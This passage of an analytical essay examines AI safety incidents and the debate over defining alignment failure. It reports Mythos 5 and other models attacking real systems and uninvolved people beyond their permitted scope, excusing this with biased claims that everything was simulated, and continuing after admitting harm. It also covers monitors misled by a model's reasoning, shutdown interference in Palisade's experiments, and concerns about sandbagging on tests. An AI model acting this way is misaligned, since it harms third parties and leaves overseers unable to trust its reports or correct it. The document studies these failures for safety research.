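In the first experiment, which examined how the model interpreted its evidence, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without any of the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such a sign only three times, in about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the other 27% it didn't address whether the system was real.

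These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model commented only when the subject came up. Anthropic had also assured the original model that there was no internet access, so it may reasonably have taken real systems for simulated ones.

But an assurance should lose its force as evidence against it builds up. Suppose it makes a simulation 99 times as likely as reality, and each new piece of evidence is twice as likely to turn up in reality as in a simulation. After seven independent pieces, the odds are

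2⁷ : 99 = 128 : 99

in favour of reality. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions.

Its stated view moved the other way. Anthropic's researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400.

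Other details suggest that something besides the evidence shaped these answers. When the researchers described a question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

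The remaining experiments tested whether correcting the belief would change the behaviour. In each one, the researchers replayed part of the run with something added.

| What the researchers added | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Evidence of a real system, just before the model committed to its plan | It stated that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time either way |
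| One line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never took the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
| A reminder of which systems were in scope, as the last thing in its context | It stopped in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder one turn earlier | It stopped in 55% |
| The same reminder two turns earlier | It stopped in 45% |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
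| No reminder | It never stopped |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the July account. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead because it was confident it was in a simulation, greatly reducing that confidence should have made it less likely to go ahead. Instead, its statements changed but its behaviour stayed about the same.

The second row is more favourable to the model, since its belief evidently had some influence. But it is reckless to refrain from harm only when harm is certain, just as it is reckless to keep pointing a gun at people while unsure whether it is loaded. So Mythos 5 should have held back earlier, even if the earlier evidence left room for doubt and it behaved well once the doubt was gone.

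The reminders are harder to interpret. When reminded, Mythos 5 was willing to respect the limits of the exercise, but most of the reminder's effect was gone three turns later, although the reminder was still in its context. Anthropic calls this tendency to keep doing what it has been doing a momentum effect, and suspects that it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence. Momentum could be a defect of attention as easily as one of motive. Something similar happened in the compaction experiments, where an agent sometimes deleted emails even after the researchers had repeated the user's restriction.

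Anthropic also found a practical reason to distrust stated reasoning. One of its monitors is a language model that reads records of other models' work and flags dangerous conduct. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat them as having no real stakes. When researchers left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's own reviewers had been misled in much the same way in July.

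Tools that examine a model's internal calculations added little evidence. One of them, which translates patterns of activity into sentences, described the environment as real in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called it simulated. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

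### Where the bias may have come from

The search for a cause turned up ordinary mistakes in training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. Anthropic suggests that its models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are uncertain, much as image classifiers learn to use grass to identify cows. In roughly 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model correctly believed it was in a simulation and excused reckless or dishonest conduct because, it reasoned, nothing was real. Anthropic finds that inference worrying even when the belief is true.

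Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, its scores on alignment tests were only slightly worse, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls this a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model.

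The cause remains uncertain. Anthropic found no single root cause, and training doesn't seem to have directly rewarded milder forms of biased reasoning, since they didn't become more common as it went on. If the explanation is roughly right, though, the case resembles the GPT-2 model with the reversed reward, because in both an error in building the system produced a model with a bad disposition. The term "operational failure" describes the open connection and perhaps the training decision, but not what Mythos 5 did once it was connected.

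Anthropic states several limits of the experiments. A replay starts from a record that already contains misconduct, and the model may just be continuing it. Another model invents the outside systems' responses, which may be unconvincing. Answers to follow-up questions changed with how the questions were worded. Language models did most of the grading, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

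### Different verdicts on the other models

The same tests gave milder results for the other models, and for different reasons.

**The internal research model**, unlike Mythos 5, checked whether the internet it could reach was real. It spent a long time testing this after its assigned target went offline, and wrongly concluded that the internet was a complete replica. It classified 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw the pieces one at a time classified 66% that way. So its reading was also biased, but less severely than Mythos 5's, and it at least partly conceded this every time the researchers raised it.

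In July, Anthropic had credited the model with stopping by itself when it recognised a real company. Replays from the same point made this look more like luck, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. It backed off every time the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the company was real, and never when the sentence said everything was simulated. By the test of correction, this model's behaviour is a much better candidate for a real mistake than Mythos 5's. When given a clear way to abandon the task without penalty, the model also took it in every replay that started when its target had just gone offline.

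Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. Its error was about permission, not about whether the company was real. It described the company to the researchers as real 89% of the time. In 75% of its answers it described itself as authorised, apparently because the company's site was reachable from the exercise. As one would expect with an error about permission, extra evidence that the company existed didn't change its behaviour. A notice in the company's system forbidding access cut its rate of engagement with the site from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

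Opus 4.7 seems to have held a false belief that responds to correction, since it always conceded that it had no authorisation when the researchers asked who exactly had granted it. But it questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of replays, even though it had everything it needed to reach the right answer. By the Codex definition, that makes it misaligned. Anthropic calls the attack reckless but rates this transcript as less worrying than the one from Mythos 5.

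In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the exercise was impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of a fault in the test software. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine that it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic is least concerned about this case, though it has studied it less closely. The bug explains much of what happened, since a working exit command would probably have ended the run.

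### When the internet connection was deliberate

A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is a useful comparison because the institute had deliberately enabled internet access. This was then its standard practice, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The Record reports that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across seven models and 122 runs, 17 involving Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

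The set-up was still partly to blame. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute hadn't told the models to stay off the internet and was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including staying within the limits it has been given. That definition is so broad that the incident was bound to count as an alignment failure. The institute's experiments are more interesting than the label because they are also relevant to the narrow definitions.

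In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a software project maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed this run from just before the attempt in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They summarised the record, as the original test software had done, and removed wording that misleadingly called real people simulated. Then they added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and the internet was real.

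With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays.

Both conditions of the Codex definition hold here. Mythos 5 could refrain, as it did in 22 of those last 25 replays, and it understood what was wanted well enough to say so. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. That would be a failure of generalisation, and it would also explain why a model can give all the right answers when questioned but still behave badly during such tasks.

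The position of the correction may explain why this result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped the original route. Anthropic placed its line in the latest output the model received, whereas the institute placed its clarifications in a long summary of earlier work. When the explicit ban came last, it worked in 88% of replays, compared with 90% for Anthropic's reminder.

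Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 probably engages in motivated reasoning. They listed 15 types of invalid argument that models gave for believing that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer had to be a bot because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments pointed towards a simulation, and Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

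The one-sidedness of the bad arguments is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was real, so an honest but confused reasoner would also make most of its bad arguments for the false conclusion. The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is better evidence, because confusion about the facts can't explain why a model goes ahead when it states the facts correctly.

Other models showed the gap as well. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

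### Models that held back

The institute also built 100 simulated security exercises to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 did so in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

A low score can have different explanations. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, their reasoning mostly cited scope or harm, while GPT-5.5's mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's perfect score may therefore reflect a lack of skill or opportunity as much as good intentions, and a more capable model with the same disposition could do worse. This is the reverse of the Codex test, because one has to know whether a system was able to behave badly before giving it credit for behaving well.

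The newer Claude models are also hard to judge because they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the newer models' improvement to better alignment, because it might come from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge for a related reason. In 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it received were fabricated.

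Anthropic met the same problem in its own simulated exercises. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, and every model that did so had first concluded that the environment, or at least the people in it, wasn't real. That conclusion is correct in a simulation. An exercise convincing enough to fool the model would be a better test, but a model that has learned to suspect simulations everywhere may also suspect one when dealing with real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

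### Apparent resistance to shutdown

In another well-known case, closer examination supported the less alarming explanation. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple mathematics problems. It told them that the computer might shut down before they finished and that they should allow this. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, interfered with the shutdown program and kept working. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

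In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind re-examined the shutdown experiment. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it was trying to finish its problems, which it took to be its main job. Its instructions conflicted and didn't say which one took priority. When the researchers said explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped interfering. Gemini also always obeyed when they removed the conflict and asked it to shut itself down mid-task.

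Here the models' reasoning and their response to correction support the same explanation, which wasn't true for Mythos 5. Clarifying the priorities changed what these models did, while 16 clarifications about the maintainer changed only what Mythos 5 said. The milder reading is still incomplete, because the original instruction to allow the shutdown was already fairly clear, and a model that treats finishing a few sums as more important has its priorities wrong even if it has no wish to survive. Palisade later reported that some models, including Grok 4, still interfered when explicitly told not to. So the confusion explains the behaviour of the three models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested much better than it explains that of every model.

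### Incidents that nobody can replay

All the strongest evidence in these cases came from people who could run the model again, but most failures in ordinary use leave only a conversation or a screenshot. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected nearly 700 incidents from exchanges that users had posted on X. It calls them "scheming-related", a category that includes systems acting against their users' intentions as well as covert or deceptive conduct, so an incident can be counted before anyone has established a motive.

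That is a sensible way to collect warnings, but the total is not a count of AI systems that schemed. A screenshot of Summer Yue's exchange with her email agent would look like deliberate disobedience, because it would not show that the program had compacted the conversation and dropped her instruction. With the full record, an investigator could restore the instruction and see whether the agent still deleted anything.

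## Should implementation failures count as alignment failures?

Some writers exclude implementation failures from alignment failures, some include them, and others treat the two as separate kinds of safety failure. Two investigators can therefore agree on what happened in an incident and still disagree about whether to call it an alignment failure. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what researchers study, how companies describe their progress and whom people blame when a system does harm.

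### The case for leaving them out

Paul Christiano and others who favour a narrow definition make three main claims:

1. Giving a system good motives takes different methods from making it skilful.
2. Skill improves with ordinary development, which companies already have reason to pursue.
3. A system that means well helps people find and correct its mistakes.

Christiano contrasted two disasters that call for different methods of prevention. In one, an AI runs a physics experiment that goes catastrophically wrong because nobody understood the danger. In the other, an AI secretly plots to kill everyone. Better physics would prevent the accident but wouldn't stop the plot. He argued that if "alignment" covered everything that makes an AI turn out well, it would include almost all research on preventing catastrophes, even parts of physics. Unlike the AI in the accident, the plotting AI knows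 people would object, which is why it keeps its plan secret. Christiano accepted that a well-meaning AI could in principle kill everyone by mistake, and thought any sensible definition of alignment would have to allow for this.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, doubts that the line is clear enough. For example, an AI that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's goals can get them entirely wrong if it starts from poor assumptions about how people behave. She asked where "being wrong about what the user wants" ends and optimising something unrelated begins. Wei Dai had asked Christiano a similar question, and Christiano replied that he had no formal definition but that nobody else had a convincing one either. No AI will know everything relevant about people's preferences, so "aligned" or "safe" must mean something weaker than never getting those preferences wrong.

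That is a fair defence of a vague term, but it weakens the claim about methods. If a developer trains Anna's assistant to open both files before deleting one as a duplicate, that training could count as teaching it a skill or as teaching it to care about her documents. The methods differ most at the extremes, and many real failures are somewhere in between.

The claim that skill will improve anyway has directly affected research plans. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan to prevent AI from doing severe harm, and they leave mistakes out of it. One reason they give is that mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so more capable systems should make fewer of them, and many people are already working on capability.

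*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) applies the same reasoning to experiments. The researchers looked for agents that caused harm while following innocent instructions. They used each agent's chain of thought to filter out "general mistakes", in which the agent had a harmless goal but lacked the ability to achieve it safely. The filter was meant to isolate problems that better capabilities alone won't fix. But it relies on stated reasoning, which misled Anthropic's reviewers in July 2026.

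According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems generally became more reliable in the year before its publication, and hallucinations became less common. But no combination of methods yet provides the reliability that critical uses require. The report also says that many of the harms affect people outside the companies, and that legal liability for them is unclear. A company has less reason to fix an error that damages a stranger's server than one that makes its assistant lose customers' contracts, because it will soon hear from the customers. Ordinary development can also miss rare errors, as it did with KataGo's weakness against ring attacks.

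Dai's main objection is that some urgent problems end up under "competence", where people may assume they matter less. These include helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. Even an AI with good motives could corrupt people's values by accident. It might give them power, or put them in unfamiliar situations, faster than their moral judgement can adapt. It might invent entertainment they can't resist, or answer a sincere ethical question with a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. Commercial pressure wouldn't correct such errors, because customers would be happy with the results.

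Christiano did not deny that such problems could matter, and he listed several himself, including an AI that gives in to blackmail when it should have refused, and one that makes a binding agreement with a rival that its owners later regret. He said he wouldn't call any of them alignment problems. People will face these decisions whether or not they build AI, and the techniques for making them well are probably unrelated to the techniques for building an AI that won't kill us outright.

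Dai also worried that someone who heard a researcher was optimistic about "alignment" might conclude that the whole problem of making AI turn out well was nearly solved. Dai suggested calling the narrow problem "AI motivation" instead. Christiano objected that this would sound like machine psychology rather than engineering, and that most people already used "alignment" in roughly his sense. He preferred to call the wider field "beneficial AI". Dai was willing to accept that name if everyone else would, but it never became standard. Christiano agreed to be more explicit about the purpose of each piece of work, and said he usually described the goal as an AI that is "at least trying to help us get what we want".

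Dai's objection is a good reason not to use the definition to rank problems, as Christiano himself came to accept, but it gives us no reason to think that motives and skill are the same thing.

The most important of the three claims is that a well-meaning system helps to correct its own errors, because this explains why motives might deserve priority. If Anna's assistant deletes a contract by mistake but wants to serve her, it will tell her and accept her correction, whereas an assistant that wants to stay in use will hide the deletion.

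Kosoy replied that a well-intentioned AI can mistakenly make a sophisticated plan that is catastrophic for the user. In her example, an AI that wants to help becomes convinced that it is in a simulation controlled by another AI, and takes an irreversible step as a result. A defender of the narrow definition thought this was possible but would be surprising, especially if developers also trained the AI to be corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. The defender argued that an AI could hardly be called well-meaning if it could predict that its user would refuse and went ahead anyway. Kosoy answered that the false belief might be what stopped it from predicting the refusal. She added that if corrigibility has to be a separate requirement, good intentions alone are not enough. She seems right about that, though her example is far-fetched. Mythos 5 also mistook the real world for a simulation,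 but its reasoning was probably too biased for this to count as an innocent error.

Some errors can't be undone, however willing the system is to help afterwards. Christiano answered that an AI can recognise a momentous decision without knowing the right choice, and could then consult someone. Working out which binding agreements are good may take great sophistication, but noticing that an agreement constraining all of one's future behaviour is a big deal takes very little. He thought his critics were imagining a system that was very clever in some ways and "implausibly dumb" in others. Similarly, Anna's assistant can know that deletion, unlike archiving, is permanent without knowing which contracts matter.

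Dai didn't find such uneven abilities implausible, and KataGo's blunders support him. He also pointed out, in a related exchange, that what counts as reversible depends on what people value. Nobody can reverse every consequence of an action, so we call it reversible if we can restore the things we care about. Archiving a message seems safe, but if Anna had to sign the contract by Friday, she could lose the deal because the message was hidden for a week. Christiano's answer therefore works well for obviously drastic actions and less well for actions whose importance depends on facts the system doesn't know.

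### The case for including them

Supporters of a broad definition can also make three claims:

1. The principal bears the result, whatever its cause.
2. A trained network has no separate part that holds its goals.
3. A narrow label draws attention away from accidents.

Anna has lost her contract in all six versions of the story, and she may not care why. A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which helped to introduce the term "AI alignment", has defended a concept of "outcome alignment" on similar grounds. On this view, researchers should focus on the outcomes they want, and a precise technical concept that is only a loose proxy for those outcomes can distract them. In everyday use, the word "aligned" doesn't require good intentions either. Engineers align the parts of a machine, and two countries can be aligned for a while because their circumstances happen to match.

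A critic replied that an AI could desperately want to murder everyone and still count as aligned if its makers had ensured it couldn't get away with it. The defender compared this to many political alliances but conceded that such analogies are flawed. The critic's example shows that caring about results is also a reason to care about causes, because a murderous system in a secure box produces the same results as a friendly one only until someone opens the box.

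The claim about networks is correct as far as anyone knows. Engineers can't find a language model's goals in one part of the network and its skills in another. Training adjusts the same weights for both, and in the experiments on emergent misalignment, training on a single dataset often damaged both conduct and competence. Kosoy concluded that intent alignment depends on how we interpret what an algorithm does, as well as on the algorithm itself.

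Nobody can find a separate part of an employee's brain that holds loyalty either, but employers can often tell a dishonest bookkeeper from a careless one. The careless bookkeeper's errors don't reliably favour the bookkeeper, and they become rarer after someone points them out. Researchers can apply similar tests to AI systems by correcting a belief or predicting choices that they haven't yet observed. The distinction is still meaningful without a separate goal component, though it is harder to establish.

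There is good evidence that accidents deserve attention. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents offline and paired each with a control that lacked only the supposed cause. The reported harm recurred in 89% of the 108 replications. Most incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker. Instead, the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. Agents running on five current models repeated the mistake in 18% to 33% of runs when the supposed cause was present, and rarely did any harm when it was absent.

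Defences against hidden malicious instructions would not have helped, because these incidents involved no such instructions. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models. The researchers also recommend keeping the credentials for live systems out of the agent's reach. Their results fit the "hot mess" forecast of industrial accidents, at least for now. However, a collection of reported incidents is a poor guide to rare or well-hidden failures, because people can't report what they haven't noticed. Accidents can also receive attention without being classed as alignment failures. Aviation, for example, has a large profession devoted to preventing crashes.

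A common objection to the broad definition is that it counts every wrong answer as misalignment. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) defines misalignment so broadly that an AI system is misaligned if it performed a task with traits other than those workers would have preferred, for example by being imaginative when they wanted it to be practical. By this definition, misaligned AI caused most of the incidents across the sectors studied. That finding may be useful to designers, but it provides almost no evidence about whether any of the systems had a dangerous aim.

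Supporters of a broad definition can avoid this by limiting the definition to serious harm. In an earlier discussion with Dai and Christiano, a researcher described the alignment problem as using very capable AI for some ambitious purposes without inadvertently causing anything terrible. By that description, a physics accident that killed millions would count as an alignment failure, but a wrong answer to a trivia question would not.

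*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) raises a different problem that a threshold for serious harm doesn't solve. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word could refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. If investigators choose among these meanings only after something has gone wrong, they can describe almost any harm as "unintended". Misalignment then becomes an explanation for failure that no evidence could refute. Harm is also unreliable evidence of misalignment, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may never have the opportunity to.

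Großmann imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The AI would have seemed perfectly aligned, given what people knew and wanted then. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm to society, someone judging alignment by results would have to conclude that the AI had been misaligned all along. It is also unclear how many years they should wait before judging.

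He compares this to negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time, not just by how it turned out. He thinks alignment should likewise be judged against a target that people set in advance.

This is a strong objection to judging by hindsight, but a broad definition doesn't require hindsight. Anna told her assistant beforehand to delete nothing except spam and exact duplicates. Deleting the signed contract broke that instruction whether or not she ever needed the document, and the developer could have tested for this failure before selling her the product. The objection is stronger for unspoken wishes. If the assistant deleted her tax records under an instruction that didn't mention them, we would have to reconstruct what she had wanted, and her anger afterwards might bias our answer.

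In law, negligence doesn't require a bad motive. A driver who means well but doesn't look before turning is negligent, while one who hits a pothole that nobody could have seen is not. Großmann doesn't draw this consequence from the legal comparison, but if we judged AI systems in the same way, we would blame them for careless errors as well as hostile acts, and excuse harm that they couldn't have foreseen. Claude Opus 4.7 would probably fail this test, because it could have worked out that it had no permission to attack a real company. This standard is broader than Christiano's but narrower than task reliability.

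Großmann thinks problems would remain even if the target were fixed in advance, because people disagree about what they want and change their minds, and an AI system may help to change them. He calls this last possibility "performative target shift", in which a system alters the values that people later use to judge it. This closely resembles Dai's worry about the accidental corruption of values, but Dai used that worry to argue for a broader research agenda, while Großmann uses the idea to argue that alignment is poorly defined.

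### Separate categories under the heading of safety

A third option is to stop arguing about what "alignment" includes and list the dangers separately. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide the risks from AI into four areas, chosen mainly because they call for different remedies:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
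- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs will do so.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interactions of many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault.

Rohin Shah, the DeepMind plan's lead author, had earlier preferred to divide the problem into motivation and competence. The plan focuses on misuse and misalignment, and leaves out mistakes partly because they involve no adversary. Ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes very unlikely, and the researchers expect it to work about as well for AI. By "severe" they mean harm to humanity as a whole, which excludes a fatal crash by a driverless car.

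They make two exceptions. An AI scientist might develop a dangerous technology without realising what it could do, and military competition might push governments to use AI in situations where one error could be disastrous. Besides making systems more capable, they suggest keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, introducing it in stages, and using "shields", which check that each action is safe before the system carries it out.

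The boundary between misalignment and mistakes depends on what a system "knows", a word the researchers use very broadly. A system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for an "intrinsic reason" that its designers wouldn't endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, even if it couldn't put it into words, so the factor must be present in the system or its training. An extrinsic reason depends on surroundings that the system has no information about. For example, a joke about death that is funny in general would be a mistake, not misalignment, if it hurt a user who was at a funeral and hadn't said so.

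This definition doesn't easily fit all of the researchers' own examples. They also class as a mistake an AI system's advice to put glue on pizza, which came from taking a sarcastic comment seriously. But an inability to recognise sarcasm comes from the model and its training, not the user's surroundings, so it seems to be an intrinsic reason under the definition, which would make the glue advice misalignment. The same applies to many failures of skill. The researchers also attribute mistakes to a lack of capability, so they seem to intend a much broader category than mistakes caused by missing information.

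The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides what it calls malfunctions into reliability challenges and loss of control. It discusses misalignment under loss of control, because a system with conflicting goals might deceive people or resist being shut down. But it defines reliability as the extent to which a system works as its developer or user intended, which, taken literally, makes every misaligned system unreliable. It also lists a reliability failure that is more about goals than skill, in which several agents mismanage a shared resource because each one's incentives conflict with the welfare of the group.

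The table applies both schemes to Anna's assistant, with one new case.

| What happens | Shah and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| The archive tool erases a message it failed to copy, without warning the model | Mistake | Reliability |
| The model takes an unreadable attachment for spam | Mistake by the short definition, arguably misalignment by the precise one | Reliability |
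| Training rewarded an empty mailbox | Misalignment | Misalignment, and unreliable by definition |
| The model deletes the contract to stay in use | Misalignment | Misalignment, and unreliable by definition |
| A stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to delete the contract, and the model obeys | Closest to misuse, though the stranger isn't the user | Reliability, as the result of an attack |

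Both schemes can tolerate overlap between categories. Shah and colleagues say their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and they recommend combining remedies when a case falls under more than one. Overlap becomes a problem when an organisation also uses the categories to decide which failures to leave out. If a failure of skill could be either a mistake or misalignment, the choice of label determines whether DeepMind's plan covers it.

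Failures can also be classified by the stage of engineering at which they arise, without mentioning motives. Part of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is organised by such stages: defining the system's purpose, building it, and checking that it works as specified. A badly chosen reward belongs to the first stage and a mistyped one to the second, whatever the model ends up pursuing. This helps developers find which part of their process went wrong. It is less helpful when a model learns to protect itself from replacement even though its purpose, code and tests all seemed sound.

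### When fixing mistakes adds to the danger

Counting implementation failures as misalignment implies that reducing them makes a system more aligned. Jha and colleagues argue that this can be seriously misleading, because a system with bad aims may become more dangerous as it becomes more competent. They distinguish harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by "misdirected competence". Researchers who worry about misinformation have good reason to want models that hallucinate less, but those who worry about an AI takeover may object unless other safeguards come with the improvement, because a model with a more accurate picture of the world is also better at scheming. A model that understands its own situation better may make fewer blunders, but it may also be better at recognising a test and deliberately underperforming on it.

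A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let p be the probability that a system has a bad aim and s the probability that it succeeds at what it attempts. Suppose that a failed attempt at a good aim costs A and a successful attempt at a bad aim costs B, and ignore everything else. The expected harm is

(1 − p)(1 − s)A + p·s·B

Raising the success rate s makes the system safer overall only if (1 − p)A is greater than pB, where p is the chance of a bad aim, A is the harm from an ordinary failure, and B is the harm from success at a bad aim. Suppose p is 1% and A is 1 unit. If B is 50 units, raising s from 80% to 90% lowers the expected harm from about 0.60 to 0.55. If B is 1,000 units, the same improvement raises the expected harm from about 8.2 to 9.1. People can therefore agree on all the arguments and still disagree about whether to welcome a more reliable model, because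 they estimate p and B differently.

The relationship is more complicated, since skilled systems may also help people detect bad aims in other systems. Jha and colleagues show that the two goals can conflict, but not how often they do. They leave it to future research to determine how much interventions against hallucination increase the abilities needed for scheming, and whether greater awareness of its situation makes a model better at underperforming on purpose.

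They consider the objection that the different goals of alignment research rarely conflict in practice. They agree that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serves several of these goals, but say they haven't found a published argument that the goals are broadly complementary. This puts the burden of proof on those who raise the objection, although neither side has quantitative evidence.

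The trade-off also applies to some implementation failures much more than others. A model that hallucinates less is more capable in general, and could use that ability for any purpose. But if Anna's developer makes the archive tool check that each copy has succeeded, a scheming model gains almost nothing. Shields and restricted credentials make scheming harder. So the argument is a reason for caution about general improvements in skill, but not about fixing bugs.

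It is also a reason for companies to be specific about what they have improved. If a company announces that a new model is "more aligned" because it makes fewer factual errors, a reader may think the risk of hostile behaviour has fallen too. Critics call it "safetywashing" when a company presents gains in capability as gains in safety.

### Responsibility and the word "rogue"

The choice of label also affects whom people blame. After models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during tests, Ahmed (2026) asked in *‘Going rogue’*, a Fortune column published that August, whether it was time to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people. People say that other products malfunction, but that AI models "hallucinate", "escape" and "go rogue". Ahmed thought this language convenient for the companies, because human responsibility seems to fade if the public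 believes that the models act on their own. The column quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that the agents in the Anthropic case were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". It also quotes Kate Crawford, a professor who studies AI, on "accountability laundering", in which the designer, the company deploying the system, its business customer and the end user can each blame somebody else.

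*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car that causes an accident. People may talk about the car's poor judgement when the responsibility lies with its developers or operators. They may also call for a "rogue" chatbot to be punished. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), a moralised account of the attack on Hugging Face makes a better-aligned model look like the solution. But accountability requires someone who faces consequences for using authority badly, and a model does not. When engineers adjust a model after an incident, they are fixing a machine without holding anyone to account.

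*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) traces a model's judgement to the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for its tests. Singhal argues that when a model crosses a line, it crosses one that people drew without foreseeing the situation. To say that the model went rogue is "to report a gap in human ...".

The more technical word "misalignment" has also drawn criticism. *Deviant Machines* (2026) calls it "the developer's word" because it keeps the analysis inside the developer's own boundaries. For instance, when Mythos 5 published harmful software, a public repository accepted it and outside systems installed it. An inquiry into the model's motives would overlook the safeguards that failed in the repository and those systems.

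Other commentators reply that calling these incidents engineering failures misses what the models did. They argue that ordinary words for motives and excuses help people predict how the models will behave, while people who use neutral engineering terms are repeatedly surprised. They add that if such behaviour was predictable from models under pressure to complete a task, as some respond, people should expect more of it, because companies put models under that pressure every day.

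There is good evidence for their side. Großmann notes that the evaluation group METR called the Hugging Face attack a "misalignment incident". One of the agents said that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope of its task, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A badly configured network explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why this one continued after acknowledging that the attack was out of scope. Seth's description doesn't fit the Anthropic incidents well either. Anthropic had set the task and failed to limit it, but nobody told Mythos 5 to publish harmful software to strangers. Anthropic later revised its diagnosis from an operational failure to one that included alignment.

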